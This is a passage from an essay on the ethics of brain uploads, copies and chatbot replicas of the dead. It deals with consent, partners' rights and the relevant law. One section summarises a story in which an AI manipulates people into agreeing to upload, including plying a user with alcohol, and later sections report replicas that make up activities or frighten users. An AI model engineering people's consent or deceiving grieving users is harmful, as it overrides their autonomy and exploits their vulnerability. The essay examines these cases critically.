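Before he leaves, Ben signs a contract promising that his copy will stay with Ana for ten years. The copy wakes up, remembers signing it, and wants to leave. Sandberg tells Live Science that contract law would need updating for when one of the parties is copied, and he asks whether a contract or a marriage would apply to both the original and the copy.

There is some reason to hold the copy to what the signer agreed to. He has as much psychological continuity with the signer as anyone could require, and when Ana was copied, both Anas were answerable for her debt to her brother.

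But Ben himself couldn't have given this kind of consent irrevocably. A patient who has agreed to an operation may change her mind on the way to the theatre, and Ben, who once vowed to stay with Ana, has just left her. The copy is free to leave too, whether he counts as Ben or as somebody else who never agreed to stay, so we don't have to settle which theory of personal identity is right. Ana's debt to her brother is different, because he can get his money back without anyone having to live with him.

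A contract like Ben's is also open to abuse, because the signer may expect somebody else to serve the ten years. If Ben thought, as Cerullo does, that he would continue as both men, he would probably read the terms more carefully.

Sandberg leaves open whether an emulated volunteer may agree to a very painful or even lethal experiment when the researchers plan to delete her afterwards and restore her from a backup. Prevailing views about scientists who experiment on themselves rule this out, though he notes that ideas about acceptable risk have changed before. Suppose Ana volunteers on Monday but begs the researchers to stop halfway through the experiment on Tuesday. They should stop, because she is in pain and has withdrawn the consent she gave on Monday. This holds even if Sandberg is right that losing only the memories since the last backup is a "partial death" that seems less bad than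 an ordinary one.

Consent before copying is useful because nobody can ask a copy in advance whether he wants to exist, and Ben knows better than anyone how his copy would feel about waking up with Ana. Ben's agreement can give the company permission to start the copy and then ask the copy himself.

People can also protect their future copies before they are scanned. Chomanski suggests that if emulation preserves personal identity, people could contract with a protection agency before they are emulated. A work of fiction, *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), imagines terms that bind any operator who runs an emulated person called LoadBear. The operator must give LoadBear uncensored access to at least one of several outside bodies, ranging from the Government of Canada to the regional government of Niagara. The operator may edit LoadBear only with prior permission, or if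 a recognised third party verifies that the edit is necessary and the least bad option. Unlike Ben's contract, which tries to restrict the copy, these terms restrict the operator, and Ana would be wise to insist on similar ones.

### What may a partner claim over Ana's own choices?

While Ana and Ben are still together, Ana may want to do things to herself that would change Ben's life. He could claim a veto, a right to be consulted before she decides, or only a right to be told in time to make his own plans. He could also have no claim at all.

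Ben should get a veto only over things that are partly his, such as his and Ana's joint savings, decisions about their daughter Eva, and his own part in Ana's plans. On other matters, how much he can claim should depend on how much the choice would change the marriage and how hard it would be to undo.

| What Ana wants to do | What Ben may claim |
|---|---|
| Upload destructively | To be consulted while she can still back out |
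| Make a copy of herself | To be consulted, with a veto over joint money, joint decisions about Eva and his own role |
| Edit her feelings for him or her memories of him | To be consulted |
| Edit something unrelated to him | Nothing |
| Pause for a weekend | To be told |
| Pause for ten years | To be consulted, and not to have to wait for her |
| Run too fast or slow for conversation | To be consulted, and to be told when it will start |
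| Delete herself | To be consulted, with a delay before it happens |

Refusing Ben a veto is hardest when the uploading is destructive. Sandberg compares destructive uploading to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. He also warns that early scans may be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations whom we would have a duty to look after. In practice, much of that care would fall to Ben, so he should hear the odds from the clinic himself and have time to argue with Ana. But it is her brain, and if she were dying, a veto would let him deny her what may be her only chance of survival.

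If Ana copies herself, the copy will know everything that her husband, Ben, has told her in confidence. Sandberg asks whether copies should start with equal shares of the original's property. If Ana and Ben have €60,000 in joint savings, half of it is Ben's, so Ana and her copy should start with €15,000 each. Splitting the money equally between all three would leave Ben with €20,000, and Ana could reduce his share further by making more copies. Ben also doesn't have to be the copy's husband, though he may choose to be her friend.

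Ana can give up the drums without asking anyone. If she plans to have her love for Ben removed, he should hear about it beforehand, but he can't forbid it, just as he couldn't forbid her to fall out of love with him over time.

Ana herself may have the best claim to a veto over edits to her. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states of a digital mind could observe the effects of a modification and then approve or veto it. The company would save Ana's state on the first of June, then edit the running Ana. At the end of the month, it would start the saved Ana and show her the results. Ben would be a useful witness, since he would have lived with the edited Ana for a month.

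If the saved Ana says no, though, the edited Ana may beg to stay as she is. Her earlier agreement to the procedure doesn't settle the matter, for the same reasons Ben's contract didn't. But her wish to stay edited may just be a product of the edit. It isn't clear whose wish should prevail, so the trial should be short enough that neither has much to lose.

While Ana is paused, she can't complain if the company forgets to restart her. Chomanski proposes letting people sue on behalf of emulated animals, which can't speak for themselves. A paused person is in much the same position, and Ben is the obvious person to sue for Ana.

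Running at a different speed is more like moving abroad, in that Ana doesn't need Ben's consent. The right to live in real time, which Sandberg suggested in a talk, according to Gizmodo's report, would be hers, so she can waive it. She may spend a subjective century on mathematics while one autumn passes for Ben, but she should tell him beforehand so that he doesn't find out by calling her and getting no answer he can understand.

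None of this should help a violent husband find or delay a wife who is escaping him. If Ana says that she is afraid of Ben, the company should drop the requirement to consult him, and it should not ask her for proof. If she is lying, Ben misses only a conversation, which is far less than she could lose if the company disbelieved a true claim.

Couples may also promise each other more than this. If Ana and Ben agree that neither will upload without the other, Ana wrongs Ben by going ahead alone, and he has good reason to be angry. The clinic can ask her whether she has talked to him. It shouldn't turn her away, because that would let the promise give Ben control over her body long after she had stopped wanting to keep it.

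### When the family won't let her stop

After several subjective centuries, Ana has had enough and asks the company to permanently stop running her. Ben and her brother can't bear to lose her, and offer to pay for another hundred years.

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for judging how we treat virtual animals. MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?* quotes him reasoning in a similar way about people. If it is wrong to pull the plug on a biological human in some condition, it is wrong to do so to an emulation in the same condition. Sandberg is thinking of damaged emulations, and he worries that we could end up with many such patients who need a lot of resources and have no realistic prospect of a cure. (The article's author, Michael Cook, thinks that ideas like these reduce some arguments for animal rights to absurdity.)

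The analogy also supports Ana. If a competent patient may refuse a ventilator, a competent upload may refuse the computation that keeps her running. Ben and her brother may plead with her, and she should listen to them. But they are asking the company to make her go through experiences she has refused, and their love doesn't entitle them to that.

The company might argue that Ana isn't competent. MercatorNet raises the possibility of a virus that makes an emulation schizophrenic or anorexic, and if something like that explains Ana's wish to stop, the company should offer to treat it first. However, it can't use the wish itself as proof that she is ill, because then no upload could ever stop.

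Pausing Ana would stop her experiences and let her family keep hoping. She may be glad to accept this compromise if she is only tired. But if she doesn't want anyone to wake her in a hundred years, storing her just postpones the decision to override her.

Her family could also let this Ana be stopped and start a backup from two centuries ago, when she still enjoyed her life. The earlier Ana would not be running against her will, but the family would be searching Ana's versions for one who agrees with them, much as the company did with the hundred Bens. Ana should be able to refuse this use of her backups, as Ben could refuse the use of his, and the company should ask her about them before it stops her. If the family has already started the earlier Ana, an objection does not justify deleting her, because she wants to live.

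### When everyone says yes

*Friendship is Optimal*, a 2012 story by Iceman, is about an operator that always gets consent. According to TV Tropes' plot summary, a programmer named Hanna builds an AI, Celest-A.I., to run an online game based on My Little Pony. The AI's purpose is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". It may upload people or alter their minds only if they agree aloud or in writing, but they don't have to understand what they are agreeing to. The AI may not coerce anyone, but it may arrange events so that they agree.

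One character, David, agrees to upload after the AI plays on his loneliness and failures at dating. Another, Lars, agrees while drunk on a single virtual beer, though going by the summary, the AI seems to have put much more alcohol into his blood. Lars has a terrible first month as a pony, then learns that the AI could have changed his mind so that he enjoyed it. He asks why it didn't set things up so that he would want the change, and the AI stares at him until he realises that it had set things up that way.

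The agreement Lars gave while drunk is easy to condemn, since most legal systems wouldn't accept it. His second agreement is harder to fault, because he was sober, knew what the edit would do, and asked for it himself. Bostrom and Shulman say that informed consent doesn't reliably protect a mind's interests when somebody has engineered that consent, even if the mind is as capable as a human adult.

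Engineered consent is poor evidence that a choice is good for the people who agree to it. Suppose 30% of couples would be better off apart. After an honest adviser explains the options, 80% of those couples agree to separate, as do 10% of the couples who would be better off together. Out of every 100 couples, 24 are right to agree and 7 are wrong to, so about 77% of the couples who agree are right. If a very persuasive system instead gets 99% of both groups to agree, only 30% of the couples who agree are right. That is the same as the share of all couples who would be better off apart, so their agreement provides no evidence about whether they should separate.

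Consent also matters because Ana is entitled to make decisions about her own life, even bad ones. People have always tried to persuade each other, and Ben presumably did so when he proposed to her, but he couldn't have chosen her answer in advance. If the company could have made Ana refuse as easily as it made her agree, then the decision was the company's rather than hers.

Digital minds make this sort of persuasion easier to perfect. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could experiment on exact copies of a person to find her psychological weaknesses, then use the best attack on every copy of her. The company could try a thousand ways of suggesting a separation on a thousand copies of Ana. It would then know which one worked before it spoke to Ana herself, and everything it told her might be true. A forum reply to them, *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*,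 observes that concepts such as consent took shape in a world of humans and other animals. Nobody in that world could test a conversation on copies of a person before having it with her.

The story's AI also obtains consent on behalf of people who can't give it. David's girlfriend in the game, Butterscotch, is at first a character who isn't fully real. Their romance began when he stood up for her against a bully. After David agrees to his new life and uploads, the AI gives Butterscotch a mind of her own and changes parts of her past, including the constant bullying she had suffered. Nobody could have asked her whether she wanted this new life.

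Each person who agrees to upload puts pressure on others to follow. When people who did essential but unsatisfying jobs upload, life in the physical world gets worse for everyone who remains. An operator that wanted Ana to upload could, without threatening her, recruit her brother and friends first. She would then have to choose between joining them and living without them.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting people's exposure to extremely persuasive AI, for example by requiring special interfaces or a "guardian" AI between them, and restricting such systems until better defences exist. Ana could also insist on talking to Ben, over a channel the company can't alter, before she agreed to anything large. This would help against an ordinary salesman, but a system that can persuade Ana of anything can probably persuade Ben as well. It would be safer if the request didn't come from an operator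 that has so much power over people's answers and an interest in getting a yes. The only person TV Tropes mentions the AI in *Friendship is Optimal* failing to persuade is the last man on Earth, who had nobody left to talk it over with and died without uploading.

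## What do today's digital replicas of real people show?

No operator has ever run an upload, so everything said so far about Ana and Ben rests on argument. But several companies already sell digital replicas, such as chatbots that talk like a customer's dead mother.

Some of the effects replicas have on customers would also apply to uploads. A wife's voice coming from a computer can comfort or upset her widower whether or not she exists in the computer. In both cases, it also matters who controls her messages and whether she agreed to be copied. But we can't learn from replicas what anyone owes to an upload, because a replica that feels nothing has no interests of its own, and deleting it doesn't kill anyone, though it may hurt the family.

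### How a replica works

The usual starting point is a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Campbell, Liu and Nyholm (2025), in *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?*, explain how companies fit such a model to one person:

1. The company collects things the person wrote or said, such as emails, text messages and posts.
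2. It trains the model further on this material, which engineers call *fine-tuning*.
3. When a user types a message, the model splits it into small units, converts them to numbers and calculates which units are likely to come next.
4. It converts the result back into words. These may quote the person, or they may be something she never said but might have.

Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, a Cambridge researcher interviewed for Scientific American's *AI Offers Digital Immortality for Deceased Loved Ones*, calls a digital replica's output a prediction of how the person would react in a particular context.

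Many people skip the training and describe the person to an ordinary chatbot. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who talk to replicas, and 17 of them used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot. One woman wrote out a timeline of how she and her late boyfriend met and fell in love. A man entered phrases his dead friend often used. Some users also cloned a voice from old recordings, which took a lot of time and effort.

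None of these steps requires consciousness. If Ben built a replica of Ana from twenty years of messages, it would write "I miss you" because Ana often wrote that, and it could do so without missing anyone. Campbell and colleagues argue that fluent text is poor evidence that a chatbot understands it, and they think today's chatbots are probably not conscious. Nowaczyk-Basińska goes further in Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital ‘ghosts’ of the dead?*, saying that a replica is definitely not a conscious entity, though "probably" seems safer. Even if a chatbot had experiences, Campbell and colleagues see no reason to think that its words would reflect them. A conscious replica of Ana could write "I miss you" while feeling something else, perhaps something with no human equivalent.

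### How close is the imitation?

In the best-known measurement, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built an AI agent for each of 1,052 Americans in 2024 from a two-hour interview, then had the agents answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The agents scored 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this score adjusts for people's own inconsistency. Park's team divided each agent's accuracy by how accurately the person reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For someone who repeats 80% of their answers, an agent at this level would match about 68%.

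Agents that knew only demographic facts about a person scored about 70% on the same scale, so the interview added roughly 15 points and demographics accounted for most of the score. The test covered only questionnaires and set tasks. *Identity from the Outside* points out that nobody tested whether the agents could pass for the participants in conversation, whether someone close to them would be convinced, or whether the likeness would last, which are the things Ben would care about.

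Later projects have more data, but they haven't clearly answered these questions. *InterviewSim* (2026) uses more than 11,000 hours of public interviews with 1,000 people, or about eleven hours each. It found that interviews can improve an imitation, but how much depends on how the system uses them and on who or what judges the result. People may also talk differently to an interviewer than to a husband. Another group has published Twin-2K-500, a data set for building "digital twins" of over 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions. It is cited in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026).

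Other researchers want to predict populations and don't need to be right about any individual. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) uses no interviews or records of individuals. It also describes SOCRATES, an earlier system trained on people's responses in experiments. SOCRATES matched the overall spread of answers in new studies 26% better than the model it was based on. That is useful to a pollster, but a system could correctly predict that 30% of wives would forgive a certain remark and still be wrong about whether Ana would.

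Errors may also tend to make replicas more typical than the people they copy. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) cites findings that simulated survey answers can be less varied and less stable than real ones, and that models asked to represent an identity group can understate the differences among its members. If the same thing happens with individuals, a replica of somebody's grandmother will be more like a typical grandmother and lack the peculiarities her family most wanted to keep.

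### What do users do with the differences?

The surveys leave out relatives, who know the person closely but are not impartial judges of a replica. Li and Lan interviewed 26 people recruited on Chinese social media. All had talked to a replica by text or voice for at least a month, and a few for two years. The interviews lasted 40 minutes to an hour, and Li and Lan sorted the responses into themes.

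Most interviewees said the replica gave them some relief. One woman felt guilty for having once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She knew the replica wasn't real, but talking to it felt like being forgiven. Another had tried to talk to a friend about her grandfather's death, and the friend told her to move on. A chatbot is always available, and users can return to the subject as often as they like.

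Users often noticed that a replica sounded wrong, but they seldom gave up on it. A man whose uncle's replica kept forgetting things decided that forgetfulness was normal at his uncle's age. A woman told her father's replica that he never used to talk to her that way. She also said that she was gradually forgetting how stubborn and stern he had been, because she didn't want him to be like that. Corrections like hers can make a replica more convincing to the user while making it less like the person.

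The chatbots therefore tended to make the dead seem better than they had been. One woman kept her grandmother's more private history out of the chatbot, citing a saying that family shame should not be spread. The chatbot later repeated the warm memories she had put in, and users found that such memories grew stronger with repetition. An operator might alter Ben's temper and the old quarrel in a similar way, but these users altered their own memories, gradually and mostly without deciding to. If Grau is right that we owe it to people not to falsify our record of them, some of these users may be wronging relatives they love.

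Replicas also described events that users didn't remember. When the same woman showed her grandmother's replica an old photograph, the replica described a windy day when she had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. She couldn't tell whether she had forgotten this or the replica had invented it.

The study doesn't show how common any of this is, or whether replicas help people grieve. Li and Lan had no comparison group and relied on what users said about their own memories. They acknowledge that recruiting online may have attracted people who like new technology. The one-month minimum would also have excluded anyone who hated the experience and stopped after a day. Lottie Hayton, who wrote in 2024 about trying replicas of her dead parents, recognised her father's voice and her mother's smile but found the replicas distressing. She gave them up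 and spent more time with friends.

The sample is especially limited on marriage. Thirteen of the 26 had a replica of a grandparent and seven had one of a parent. Only one had lost a romantic partner, a boyfriend, and nobody had lost a spouse. The median age was 24. A young woman consulting her grandmother's replica is in a very different situation from Ben, who would be talking every evening to something that had taken his wife's place. Li and Lan say that the kind of relationship probably matters a great deal, but that they had too little data to compare different kinds.

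### Does the relationship continue?

The company YOV ("You, Only Virtual") tells customers that they never have to say goodbye. Campbell and colleagues take claims like this literally and ask whether a relationship with a replica could be a later stage of the relationship with the dead person.

Campbell and colleagues argue that a relationship can survive great changes in its character, but not a change in who is in it. Two friends may marry, divorce and end up despising each other, all within one relationship. So the difference between talking to a chatbot and living with a wife doesn't by itself rule out that the relationship continues. To show what a change of person does, they use the film *Swan Song*, in which a dying man called Cameron lets a clone with all his memories take his place at home. His wife, Poppy, never finds out. In their version, doctors then cure Cameron, who lives on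 elsewhere. It seems to them that Poppy has unknowingly started a new relationship with the clone. They compare her to a mother whose week-old baby somebody secretly swaps for its identical twin. The mother may come to love the second baby, but she isn't continuing her relationship with the first.

The comparison with the twins helps less than it seems to, because the second baby was not part of the mother's first week with its sister, while the clone remembers the whole marriage. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that psychological continuity matters more than identity will think this difference is large. Still, Poppy's marriage needn't pass to the clone while Cameron is alive, just as Ana's didn't pass to Server Ana.

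A chatbot has a far weaker claim than the clone to be the person it copies. Companies often build a replica while the person is still alive, when it plainly isn't her. Her death changes nothing in the software, so it would be mysterious if the replica became her at that moment. It has no physical continuity with her body, and if it only produces text that sounds as if it had beliefs and memories, it has no psychological continuity with her either. An upload, though, would have Ana's memories, so someone could accept everything Campbell and colleagues say about chatbots and still think that Ben's marriage continues when he talks to the upload.

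They do see a more modest role for replicas. Many psychologists who study grief think that a bond with a dead person can continue, for instance when a widower visits the grave or keeps up a family tradition. Talking to a replica could support that bond in the same way, as long as he doesn't mistake the replica for the dead person. Replicas don't always make the difference clear. When Campbell and colleagues tried one from YOV, it sometimes described itself as a virtual personality and sometimes claimed to have been watching old Hitchcock films.

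### Is it as good as the real thing?

Campbell and colleagues think a replica would be worth less to Ben than the marriage was, even considered as a different relationship. In their view, healthy close relationships get much of their value from what both people give, such as understanding, respect, trust and a free commitment to spend time together. A replica without a mind can't give any of these.

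It also has no life to talk about. If Ben asked what it had done since they last spoke, the true answer would be "nothing", but it might well tell him that it had been baking muffins. And he would have complete power over it. He could call it up at any hour, train it to please him and delete it when he was bored.

To test whether these things matter, Campbell and colleagues imagine that May has an apparently perfect friend, Jay. They hike, laugh and play board games together. But May knows that Jay has no inner life, that he never chose to be her friend and can't leave, and that he invents much of what he tells her about his day. Most of us would think an ordinary good friend was better. Since a replica is like Jay in these ways, Campbell and colleagues conclude that a relationship with one is less good in itself than a healthy relationship with a person. A hedonist, who thinks that only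 pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, would reject this, and so would someone who thinks we should judge friends only by their observable behaviour.

They don't claim to know which kind of relationship has better effects. A replica of a dead partner might relieve someone's loneliness, or keep him from meeting anyone new. If the company running it went bankrupt, he could lose her a second time. On the service Project December, a replica of one user's dead lover told her that he was in hell and would haunt her.

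Campbell and colleagues also limit their comparison to *good* human relationships. A person whose partner misunderstands or neglects her might be roughly as well off with a replica, or better, although they think many people would still prefer the flawed human. Their comparison covers only how much each relationship benefits one person, so a company that cited it to justify replacing Ben would be leaving out what Ben has to lose. If he is irreplaceable to Ana in the way that people in long marriages usually are, she would also lose him, however well the replica behaved.

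### When is it permissible to make one?

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a "minimally viable permissibility principle" in 2024, meant to be acceptable to people with very different moral views. If a digital duplicate of a real person meets five conditions, making and using it is permissible:

- Consent: the person knows who is copying them and why, can inspect the copy before anyone else uses it, and can withdraw permission later. If someone died without being asked, there should be a waiting period, perhaps like the seventy years or so for which copyright lasts.
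- Positive value: the copy does at least a little good that other people could recognise as good. Amusing yourself by talking to your own copy is enough, but a fraudster's profit doesn't count.
- Transparency: people who deal with the copy know that it is one. A patient is entitled to know whether her doctor or her doctor's copy is telling her that she has cancer.
- Mitigation: somebody takes reasonable steps to reduce the risks. Danaher and Nyholm expect this to be the hardest condition to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and hard to destroy.
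- Presence: nobody uses the copy where the real person ought to be. Their example is someone who is too busy to talk to their spouse in the evening and sends a copy instead.

Danaher and Nyholm say that meeting all five conditions is enough to make a replica permissible, but they don't say it is always necessary. A woman who makes a replica of her grandmother, who died before replicas existed, can't meet the consent condition, but she may have a good excuse. A replica can also meet all five conditions without being a good idea.

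The presence condition matters most for marriages. It explains why it is wrong for Ben to have a replica take Ana's calls: he owes her his own attention, even if he consents to the copying and she knows she is talking to a replica. Danaher and Nyholm admit that customs can change, since some cultures regard paid mourners as a mark of respect and others would find them insulting. A couple might agree that a replica may take the call when one of them is asleep, but that would have to be their own custom, not one that the company introduced to save money.

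*Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, including Nyholm, 2026) puts less weight on a single set of conditions. It proposes judging duplicates by harm and proportionality, and letting the importance of permission, transparency, authenticity and access vary with the use. This accounts for the difference between a duplicate of a historical figure in a classroom and a duplicate of someone's husband on the phone. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* objects instead that ethical conditions need enforceable legal rights behind them.

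### What if the dead and the living disagree?

Danaher and Nyholm's consent condition protects the person being copied. They also say that the person who receives the copy is entitled to know what it is, but they don't list a right to refuse it. In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) use stories about three invented products to show why that right matters. Because the stories are fictional, they show what could go wrong but not how often it does.

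In one scenario, Bianca uploads messages from her dead grandmother, Laura, to a free service called MaNana. She enjoys the conversations until she is cooking carbonara from Laura's recipe and the replica recommends a food delivery company. Laura would never have said that, and nobody had asked her whether she wanted to be copied. Bianca now feels she has been disrespectful, but she can close only her own account, and the service has no way to retire the replica.

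In another, Henry is dying and secretly makes a replica of himself for his adult children, Rebecca and Simon. After the funeral, both receive an invitation to talk to it. Simon ignores his and gets a stream of reminders, some from the replica. Rebecca finds talking to the replica comforting at first and then exhausting. When they ask the company to switch it off, the company refuses because Henry paid in advance for twenty years of service.

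Henry consented to everything, but his children didn't, so Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose *mutual consent*, which requires agreement from both the person copied and the people who are supposed to talk to the copy. They also want companies to offer a respectful way to retire replicas. The philosophers Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi would forbid people from recreating relatives who hadn't consented. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think companies couldn't verify such consent, and would instead ask customers questions, such as whether the person ever said how they wanted to be remembered. That seems like weak protection for Laura, since Bianca would have answered sincerely and gone ahead.

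If Henry were an upload, only part of this would still apply. Simon could still refuse his father's calls, and the company should still stop sending reminders. But he and Rebecca wouldn't be entitled to have Henry switched off just because they found him tiring. Henry would also have some grounds for complaint if they cut him off without a word, which the replica does not have.

In the third story, the dying mother of eight-year-old Sam builds a replica of herself to comfort him, and his father agrees. When Sam talks about her in the past tense, the replica corrects him and says that Mom will always be there. Later it begins to describe meeting him in person. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska conclude that only adults should be able to use such services, because a warning label would do little to help a grieving child. An upload of Sam's mother might be able to keep the promise to always be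 there, but Sam would still need someone to explain what the upload was.

### Whose permission does the law require?

Project December, a website that offers simulated conversations with anyone, living or dead, became notorious in 2021 because a man had used it to talk to his dead fiancée. Its first obstacle was a supplier's rule. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recount that OpenAI, whose model the site used, reportedly cut off its access for breaking safety guidelines. The site came back with its own technology. OpenAI's 2023 policy required a simulation of another person to have either that person's explicit consent or a clear label, so a labelled replica didn't need consent.

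Most of the relevant law predates digital replicas or was written for other purposes. In *A Private Law Framework for Personal AI Replicas*, Jurcys, Kozuka and Fenwick (2026) call it a patchwork and argue that it should protect people's dignity and autonomy as well as their economic interests. In California, for example, anyone who puts a digital replica of a dead "personality" into a film or sound recording has generally needed permission since 2025 from whoever holds the rights, which may be someone named in a will or otherwise the family. But the law covers only people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value, so it protects film stars but not Laura. A federal Act prohibits distributing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and Tech Policy Press' *Deepfakes and Beyond* argues that it should also apply to digital duplicates.

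China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, protects ordinary people as well as the famous. It generally forbids making or using a living person's likeness without consent, and it gives voices similar protection. If somebody harms a dead person's likeness, reputation or privacy, the spouse, children and parents can sue. Other close relatives can sue only if none of these is alive. The family has a say, but mostly after the fact, and the Code doesn't settle what happens when a widow wants a replica and her daughter objects. A grandchild, like half of Li and Lan's interviewees, usually can't sue while the grandparent's own children are living.

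In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI. The General Data Protection Regulation protects only the living, and lets each member state decide how to treat the data of the dead. If Ana died and her brother gave a company the messages she had exchanged with her husband, Ben, the Regulation would still cover Ben's data, though no longer Ana's. He could object to the company's use of what he had written to her, or of what she had written about him. In an upload, his data would be much harder to separate from hers, because Ana's brain also contains her memories of what Ben told her, and a clinic couldn't leave those out of the scan without damaging her memory of her marriage.
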